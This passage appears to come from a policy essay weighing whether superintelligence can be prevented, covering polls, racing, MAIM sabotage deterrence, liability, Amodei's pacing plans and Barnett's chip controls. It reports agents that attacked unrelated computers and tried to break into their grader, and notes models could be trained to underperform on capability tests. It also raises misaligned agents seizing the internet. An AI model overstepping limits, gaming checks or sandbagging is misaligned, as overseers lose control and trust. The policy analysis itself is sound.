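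Trump and Sacks gave incompatible accounts of the same companies. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks suspected that they were asking for regulation because it would protect them. He also said that a company afraid of its own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". That is a fair challenge to companies that blame their rivals for their own speed, but it is hard to reconcile with premise 3, which Sacks used when he warned that China would race ahead if America paused.

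Not everyone who doubts that superintelligence can be prevented has money at stake. Hanson, Kapoor and Narayanan are academics. Blumenthal had no AI product to sell and wanted to regulate the industry when he predicted that a pause would not happen. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, opposes new AI laws for a different reason. He thinks AI is a tool with separate uses in commerce, medicine and defence rather than a single technology, so governments should rely mainly on the laws that already cover those fields. Lina Khan, who fought the large technology companies as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also says that prosecutors can charge companies for dangerous products under existing law, though she would pursue new rules as well.

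Supporters of prevention also have careers and beliefs to defend. Connor Leahy, who founded the AI company Conjecture and campaigns against superintelligence, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies openly advertise it as their goal and that it is "something the government can act on now", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Companies do advertise this goal openly, whatever his reasons for saying so. Dally's claim that AI development has no chokepoint depends on how many companies can make advanced chips, so it would have been wrong even if he had worked for a charity. A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, and most of the argument's premises can be checked.

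### What the public wants

Polls in the United States and Britain have found majorities in favour of strict limits on AI, including a ban on the most capable kind, though the questions differ a good deal from poll to poll.

| Sponsor and date | Sample | Question, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, through YouGov, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law ban the development of AI smarter than humans? | 60% in favour |
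| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, April to May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible? | 80% for keeping the rules |
| Future of Life Institute, September to October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% for waiting until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

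ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for a ban, and a poll's sponsor can word questions to favour its side. Few people, for example, would say that a company should release something before showing that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute's 64% also combines people who want to wait with people who never want superhuman AI. It is a reasonable measure of support for the conditional prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but a poor one of support for a permanent ban.

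Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no such interest. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded it to strengthen America's position in technology. Their poll is therefore better evidence that Americans would accept slower progress in return for safety. But Gallup did not ask about stopping, or about whether people would still accept the delay if China did not slow down. Johnson, Sacks and Trump base their case on that condition, and some of the 80% might change their answer if a pollster added it.

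Evidence on whether people think prohibition is possible is less direct. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. People can doubt their own government's competence and still think that another government could succeed. But the two results together suggest that many Americans want limits on AI and do not expect to get them, so a politician who says that nobody can stop AI is confirming a fear these voters already have.

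Opinion in China may be different. In an Edelman poll from November 2025, which IBTimes UK also reported, 87% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. People can trust today's AI products and still fear superintelligence, and the Chinese government does not need majority support to sign a treaty. Still, an American president who wanted a joint ban could point to public anxiety at home, while Xi would be asking people to give up something most of them say they trust.

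## The policies said to follow

A politician who believes that nobody can prevent superintelligence still has to decide what to do about it. The futility argument rules out only the aim of preventing it, so choosing a policy requires some further belief, for instance that being first is safer than being second, or that a slow arrival is safer than a fast one. Five policies that people derive from the argument, or from the parts of it that are true, depend heavily on such beliefs.

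### Win the race

The Trump administration wants the United States to stay ahead. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, a plan with more than 90 recommended actions, and Sacks was one of three officials who signed its introduction. Most of the actions would help American companies develop AI faster, build data centres and sell their products abroad. The plan encourages open-weight models, in the hope that other countries will build on American ones. It also recommends stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips, new controls on parts for chipmaking machines, and the use of chip features that reveal a chip's location.

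The case for racing relies on premises 3 and 4, and on the assumption that whoever builds superintelligence first can control it. If China will build the most powerful AI it can whatever America does, and no agreement could hold both countries back, America seems better off in front. But someone who expects a rushed superintelligence to escape its owners can accept both premises and still reject racing. In the two-player game described earlier, joining a race against a determined rival made sense only if it added less than 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

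Premises 1 and 2 make victory less valuable. If copies spread and costs keep falling, China might have its own superintelligence within about a year of America's, and small groups might follow some years later. To make its victory last, a country would have to prevent others from building superintelligence too. A superintelligence might help its owner do this, in which case prevention is possible after all. Or it might bring a decisive advantage before anyone caught up, in which case a lead of a few months matters enormously, as Sacks and Bessent seem to believe.

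It is also inconsistent to say that nobody can contain AI while relying on export controls to contain chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that anyone who thinks every month counts should ask what is holding China back, and describes the Chinese industry as inventive but "starved for chips". If a shortage of chips can hold back the world's second-strongest AI industry, AI development has a bottleneck that governments can control. Dally avoided this contradiction when he told senators that AI had no chokepoint.

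Defenders of export controls answer that the controls only need to delay China. According to the Institute for Progress figures given earlier, smuggled chips and computers rented abroad supply nearly half of China's AI compute, yet American developers still have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Controls meant to preserve a lead can therefore work despite large gaps, but a ban on dangerous training runs would fail if its enforcers lost track of nearly half of a country's chips.

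The answer is sound, but it contradicts the claim that nobody can slow AI. It also weakens premise 4, because the same controls could punish a country that broke an agreement. The tools overlap too, since chips that reveal their location would help customs officers catch smugglers now and could help treaty inspectors later.

The United States has applied its controls unevenly. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September 2026 that Trump had kept the restrictions on the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment but was open to selling China the Nvidia H200, a somewhat older chip. Beijing had avoided the H200 in order to develop its own industry. The Trump administration had not taken harsher steps against smuggling through Southeast Asia or imposed sanctions on Chinese companies that systematically distilled American models. Chinese companies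 could also rent the best American chips remotely. The new rule on overseas computing addressed that gap in November.

One reason for this caution was that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for products such as precision-guided missiles. Kyle Chan of Brookings added that American data centres use many Chinese components. These are good reasons for moderation, but a government that really believed nothing else would matter if China won the race would presumably accept more harm to prevent that.

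*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic urged the government to tighten export controls, because Chinese rivals were quickly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Trump and Amodei therefore both want to keep China behind, but Trump wants to keep the lead, while Amodei wants to use some of it for safety.

Racing is reasonable if a rival is certain to build superintelligence and joining in adds little danger, but this does not justify racing before finding out whether the rival would stop. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race, other countries could lose influence over the rules for a technology that affects them too.

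### Deter rivals by threatening sabotage

A government that distrusts treaties might stop a rival from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

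The threat escalates in steps. A state that suspects a rival of trying to dominate the world through AI first spies on the project. It might then covertly hack the developer's systems to spoil training runs. If that is not enough, it can openly attack the data centres' power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb them. Each government knows that its rivals can do this, so none tries to seize a monopoly on superintelligence.

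Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers already deter one another in this way, because large data centres are vulnerable and a state that feared for its survival would attack them. They want governments to make the arrangement more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack, building large data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspection so that nobody attacks by mistake. They also propose keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists and investing in American chip factories.

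MAIM starts from the claim in premise 4 that no court or police force can make a great power keep its word. It relies on fear instead of consent, so neither side has to trust the other. But if the threat worked, nobody would build a superintelligence that their rivals opposed. MAIM is therefore a way to prevent superintelligence, at least one built by a state acting alone, and anyone who believes in it should reject the futility argument's conclusion.

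Sabotage might not work, because a saboteur has to know when to strike. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training its own successor looks from outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Spies inside a company might learn more, but even its staff may not know how capable the next model will be. If intelligence agencies judged 20 large projects a year and wrongly classed 5% of them as attempts at world domination, they would raise one false alarm a year on average, and each could lead to an attack on a nuclear power.

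Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous, because if AI took over AI research, the time between a clear warning and a superintelligence might be too short to plan an attack. A state that wanted to be safe would have to strike earlier, when the projects were still ordinary commercial ones. Clear limits agreed in advance, such as a compute threshold, would reduce this problem, but governments would then need much of the monitoring that a treaty requires.

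Sabotage also destroys less than a nuclear attack does. A wrecked data centre may take years to rebuild, but the weights of a trained model fit on a portable drive, and the developers would still know how to make another. If a failed attempt costs a state C, a successful one is worth V and rivals have a probability s of stopping it, then the attempt is worth making, leaving aside the risk of catastrophe, whenever

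(1 − s)V > sC

If V is 10, as in the earlier game, and C is 1, even a 90% chance of sabotage would not deter the attempt, because the expected gain of 1 exceeds the expected loss of 0.9. Under mutual assured destruction, C is the loss of the whole country. MAIM could raise C by threatening to escalate further, but then it would carry more of the danger of nuclear deterrence.

Barnett warns that leaders could be unwilling to commit to using military force, which he accepts a ban might need in extreme cases. He answers that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. This answer supports a treaty more than it supports MAIM, which is meant to work between states that have not restrained themselves and may not be equally worried.

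A state under such a threat can also protect its data centres, move them underground or divide them among many sites. Each step would make its projects harder to inspect. The threat of sabotage may still be useful as a last resort, and two governments that fear each other's saboteurs have a reason to negotiate. If sabotage were the whole policy, however, spies would have to solve the verification problem that makes people doubt treaties, with less access than inspectors would have.

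### Build resilience and regulate uses

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society to absorb harm than try to stop anyone from building powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend that governments fund research on AI's risks, hire more technical experts and require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems. They want early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and a duty on companies to report harmful incidents. They also want governments to encourage defenders, such as software maintainers, to use AI to find flaws before attackers do. They count a free press and fair labour markets as resilience too, because these help a society cope with shocks of any kind.

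Narayanan and Kapoor support this programme with their versions of premises 1 and 2, but the programme doesn't depend on them. More secure software would be useful even if governments could stop every dangerous training run. The premises also don't show, even if true, that resilience would be enough, because a society can patch its software against hackers but might be unable to recover from a superintelligence it had failed to control. Narayanan and Kapoor can recommend resilience as a substitute for prevention only because they also expect change to be slow and people to stay in charge.

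Most rules on AI have purposes other than preventing superintelligence, so it is a mistake to conclude, as people sometimes do, that there is little point in regulating AI at all if nobody can prevent superintelligence. A company that lets its agents hack a hospital has done harm whether or not somebody builds a superintelligence ten years later. Liability gives the company a reason to prevent the attack and gives the hospital a way to recover its losses. An audit may find the weakness beforehand, and an incident report lets other companies check whether they have the same one.

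OpenAI's accident in July 2026 shows how much a detailed report can matter. METR's investigation found that the agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves for the group and tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he names the incident as one of the two things that convinced him developers had to slow down. He says every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. Without a detailed account of what the agents did, outsiders might have mistaken the incident for an ordinary software fault.

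Liability is good at discouraging ordinary carelessness, but it works poorly against a small risk of enormous harm, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, a hundredth as much. If the damage were human extinction, no court would exist to enforce liability.

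Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation. He would hold companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with an AI law. Zvi, who quotes him, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own. Neither expects liability to prevent superintelligence, but they don't see this as a reason to weaken it.

Liability, unlike voluntary inspection, does not need the industry's permission, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection to Amodei's plan for outside evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, a power that evaluators invited in by a company lack.

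Mandatory rules can also be ineffective. Zvi doubts that legally required risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to mislead people. He thinks Anthropic has shown how this might happen by writing one safety document to comply with California's law while keeping another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the real one. This is a reason to give auditors the power to investigate and to block a release. Whether companies can evade a rule has nothing to do with whether superintelligence is inevitable, and legislators can usually improve a rule that companies evade.

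### Pace without stopping

In his two essays on pacing, Amodei partly accepts the futility argument. He thinks AI development cannot be stopped, but that companies and governments can slow it enough to make AI much safer. Under pacing as he defines it, training and technical progress would continue, but companies would have to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

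The September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give a team of outsiders permanent access to its work, including the way it trains models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that they would have desks, access badges and company laptops, with permissions mostly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors.
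- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. American competition law may forbid such agreements, so Amodei asks the government for a waiver.
- **Coordination with China.** Governments would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons, and then require tests before release. A more ambitious agreement would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and the most ambitious would be a full pause.

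In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turned the domestic part into an outline for a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. The law would also require embedded evaluators and impose the wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to help build its successor, with an exception for safety work. Regulators could hold back models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities.

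This answers part of Karpf's objection, because regulators who can block a model have a penalty to impose. It also goes well beyond anything Trump has accepted.

#### What Amodei says about stopping

Amodei's position on stopping AI has changed less than his position on slowing it. In January he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was fundamentally untenable. In September he put a full pause at the top of his list of possible agreements with China, though The Indian Express reports that he thought a pause unlikely because it would be extremely difficult to verify. In November he again called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

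Amodei's claims that a pause is infeasible and that it is undesirable need different evidence. If he thinks a pause is infeasible because China would not join or could not prove that it had, better verification might change his mind. If he thinks it is undesirable because AI will cure diseases and developers can make AI safe, he should oppose a pause even if every country would honour it. Zvi asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone who mattered, and suspects that he would not. Until Amodei answers, it is hard to know how much of his policy depends on the futility argument.

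In his January essay, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", a line Zvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei's own view that others will build powerful AI if his company does not could also be self-fulfilling, yet in the same essay, as Axios reported, he calls humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable".

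#### The limit set by the American lead

Amodei would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, a limit that comes from premise 3. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, but he estimates the present lead at six to 12 months. Even if American companies used up the whole lead, they would gain a full year only if it is 12 months, and they would then no longer be ahead.

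His solution is to lengthen the lead through controls on chips, smuggling, distillation and remote computing. The Indian Express reports that he thinks widening the lead over the next three to five years could make it easier to negotiate limits with China later. But in the September essay he fears that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If the danger is that close, a policy that takes several years to create room for caution may be too slow. He can reply that he also proposes that companies start pacing now with the lead they have, but that lead gives them much less time than he wants.

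The New Indian Express objects that his plan asks America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It applies the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state that is far behind may keep racing while the leader pauses, and stops when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. The newspaper concludes that cutting that state's chip supply will not persuade it to stop.

The thresholds given earlier from that model support both sides. Widening the gap would make China less willing to join a pause, because the harm it would have to fear before joining rises from about 1.6 to about 3.6 times the benefit of winning safely. But a wider gap would also make it much easier for America to pause alone, since the threshold for that falls from 8.9 to 1.4. Export controls fit Amodei's plan for a slower American frontier better than they fit his hope of an agreement with China.

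#### What to measure

A law on pace needs a way to measure it. The writer Nathan Lambert, on the ChinaTalk podcast's *ModelTalk*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause. Companies have begun to suggest measures. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

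Loss shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. For each fragment of text, engineers look at the probability p that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that typically gives the right fragment one chance in ten has a perplexity of 10 and a loss of about 2.30. If it improves to one chance in eight, its perplexity falls to 8 and its loss to about 2.08.

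Pachocki proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had met a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss suits this purpose partly because it can help developers forecast how strong a model will be, so a company could learn that it was nearing a limit before it finished the model. Early warning matters because, as Barnett argues, nobody can reliably undo the creation of a dangerous model.

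Kaplan warns that loss also has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. By one projection mentioned earlier, the later stages of training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by the end of 2026, so a limit on loss alone would miss more than half of it. Loss figures from different companies are also comparable only if everyone tests on the same text, split into fragments in the same way.

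The other possible limits have weaknesses of their own:

| What the law would limit | What a regulator would check | How a developer might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of operations in a run | Use better algorithms or data |
| Pretraining loss | How well the unfinished model predicts an agreed text | Put more effort into reinforcement learning |
| Capability | Scores on tests of dangerous skills | Train the model to do badly on the tests |
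| Use of a new model on its successor | The date on which staff began using it for research | Advance in steps too small to count |
| Rate of self-improvement | No accepted measure exists | Dispute the estimate |

Amodei prefers capability thresholds, set by a qualified agency, to caps on compute, but he has not proposed what the thresholds should be. Capability is closer than compute to what people fear, but testing it properly requires a trained model. A regulator who wanted to act before training would have to forecast capability, and loss might help with that.

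If a company had to wait 90 days before using each new model to develop the next, at most about four models a year could help build their successors, however good AI became at research. A wait of 60 days would allow about six. Anthropic's trial period of 14 days would allow about 26, so it would hardly restrain a developer that needed several weeks to build each model anyway. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company intends the wait to work like the control rod in a nuclear reactor.

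However, a wait limits only how often a new model can contribute. Staff could keep using the previous model during the wait, and each new model might be a bigger advance than the last. Diario TI reports that the rule would apply only to models that are "much more capable", so the rule would also need to define that phrase.

An international speed limit is harder still. Amodei offers the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the American–Soviet negotiations that capped numbers of missiles, as a model. The New Indian Express answers that satellites can be used to count missiles but not to measure how fast an AI improves itself. It contrasts this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground. An AI agreement that followed this example would start with what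 inspectors could observe, such as the number of chips in a large data centre.

#### Objections to pacing

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established companies because newcomers could not afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the article reports that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives an evaluator a reason to keep its client happy, which is a strong argument for having a regulator choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy.

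The complaint about newcomers is weaker against the November outline, which exempts smaller companies. But an agreement among the leading companies to limit their progress would still restrict competition, and the waiver that Amodei wants would exempt them from the law that normally prevents such agreements. A government would have to make sure that the companies were agreeing on safety and not on prices.

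Others think pacing does too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that AI safety experts warned the November proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that Casar responded to the proposal by promoting his bill again: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Zvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have let in the embedded evaluators but have not given them everything they promised. The evaluators lack the full access of an employee, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

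Pacing follows from the partial truth of premise 3, because a country can still wait for as long as competition allows. The claim that the world can pace but cannot stop is harder to defend. Barnett argues that governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI as to halt it, because they must be able to see who is training what. An agreement with China on a speed limit would need inspections at least as good as those for a ban on large training runs, and perhaps better, because inspectors would have to measure progress as well as check the size of runs. So if premise 4 rules out the ban, it also rules out the speed limit.

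### Keep the option to stop

Barnett accepts much of premises 1 and 2 but draws nearly the opposite of the usual conclusion. He argues that because governments may lose the ability to restrain AI, they should protect that ability now, even if they do not yet want to use it. None of his five recommendations would halt AI development.

Barnett wants governments first to identify stockpiles of chips at home and abroad and do more to stop smuggling. The next generation of AI chips should carry a tamper-resistant device that reports each chip's location, and a chip should not work if its location cannot be verified. He insists that the device always stay on, because an owner who can switch it off can move the chip undetected. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power remotely, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres.

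Controls on chipmaking equipment would keep the supply chain narrow. At a minimum, Barnett says, governments should allow exports of the equipment only to countries likely to cooperate with a future system of verification. Washington usually judges a country by whether it is a friend or a rival, but under Barnett's test even an ally would be denied the equipment if it refused inspectors.

Monitoring technology takes money and time to develop. Governments could assign the work to their own laboratories, fund outside research or require chipmakers to build the technology into their chips. The devices are meant to distinguish training from inference without seeing everything a data centre does, and they would have to withstand attack by a state. Governments that wanted to restrain AI before the devices were ready might have to switch chips off altogether, and people would then lose existing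 AI too.

Officials also need to know when to act. Developers would have to report incidents, their stocks of chips and their models' capabilities, and the law would protect employees who exposed wrongdoing. Barnett suggests adding outside audits, interviews with staff, and inspectors who work permanently at the companies, like the ones the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. These inspectors would resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators but would work for a government. Barnett concedes that researchers still cannot translate test results into a level of risk, so officials could not tell from the reports exactly when to act.

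Finally, he wants the United States and China to begin exchanging information about the locations of major data centres and the capabilities of unreleased models. This would give each side practice in trusting the other and some warning if its rival came close to building a dangerous model.

#### What it would cost

Barnett describes the costs as relatively small. They are small compared with those of a halt, though some people would bear more of them than others. A university or start-up that could no longer buy its own chips would depend on a few cloud companies, which could raise prices or refuse service. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of concentration because it makes society less resilient. Foreign customers may not want a chip that reports its location and stops working if it cannot. Some would buy Chinese chips instead, which would widen the supply chain that Barnett wants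 to keep narrow.

Sharing information also has risks, because a list of data centres would help saboteurs as much as inspectors. A government that took MAIM seriously might therefore hesitate to provide one. The United States and the Soviet Union did exchange the coordinates of their missiles under START I, but they could already destroy each other. Export controls may also make diplomacy harder, since Chinese experts already see American calls for caution as attempts to contain China.

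Once a government can locate every advanced chip and monitor large computing jobs, a later government could use the same system to favour friendly companies or watch its opponents, even if the system was never needed to stop a superintelligence. Barnett's reporting rules carry less of this risk than his chip rules, and legislators could adopt them separately. The reporting rules would also be useful under a system based mainly on liability, which he says may not require comprehensive monitoring of training.

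#### Why a closing window is a reason to hurry

The claim that control of superintelligence is becoming impossible justifies abandoning the attempt only if control is already impossible or will become so whatever anyone does. If action now would keep control possible for longer, it is most valuable before the opportunity disappears. A politician who hears the claim may still conclude that control is not worth attempting.

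The benefit of Barnett's measures shrinks whenever waiting makes them less effective. As an illustration, suppose there is a 20% chance that governments will one day want to stop AI development, and that the measures would raise their chance of being able to do so from 30% to 60%. The measures would then add six percentage points to the probability that governments both want to stop and succeed. If each year of delay cut the 30-point improvement by ten points, the benefit would fall to four percentage points after one year, two after two years and zero after three.

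Doubt about whether the window is still open reduces the benefit without removing it. If there were an even chance that it had already closed, the six percentage points would become three. Whether three points justified the drawbacks would depend on how bad an unstoppable superintelligence would be. Someone who expects a catastrophe would think the gain well worth them, while Andreessen would see only drawbacks, since he does not want anyone to stop.

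Two objections to these measures are stronger than the claim that they are futile. The first is that an option is worthless to a government that will never use it, and the present American administration has said repeatedly that it does not want to slow down. But Barnett is also thinking of future governments, and Amodei's change of view between 2023 and 2026 shows how quickly new evidence can persuade someone with a great deal to lose. The second is that the measures would gain only a few years, because algorithmic progress would eventually undermine any control based on chips. Barnett's recommendations do not include limits on research, although he thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some. Governments that adopted all five would still have to decide, before chip controls stopped working, whether to restrict research as well.
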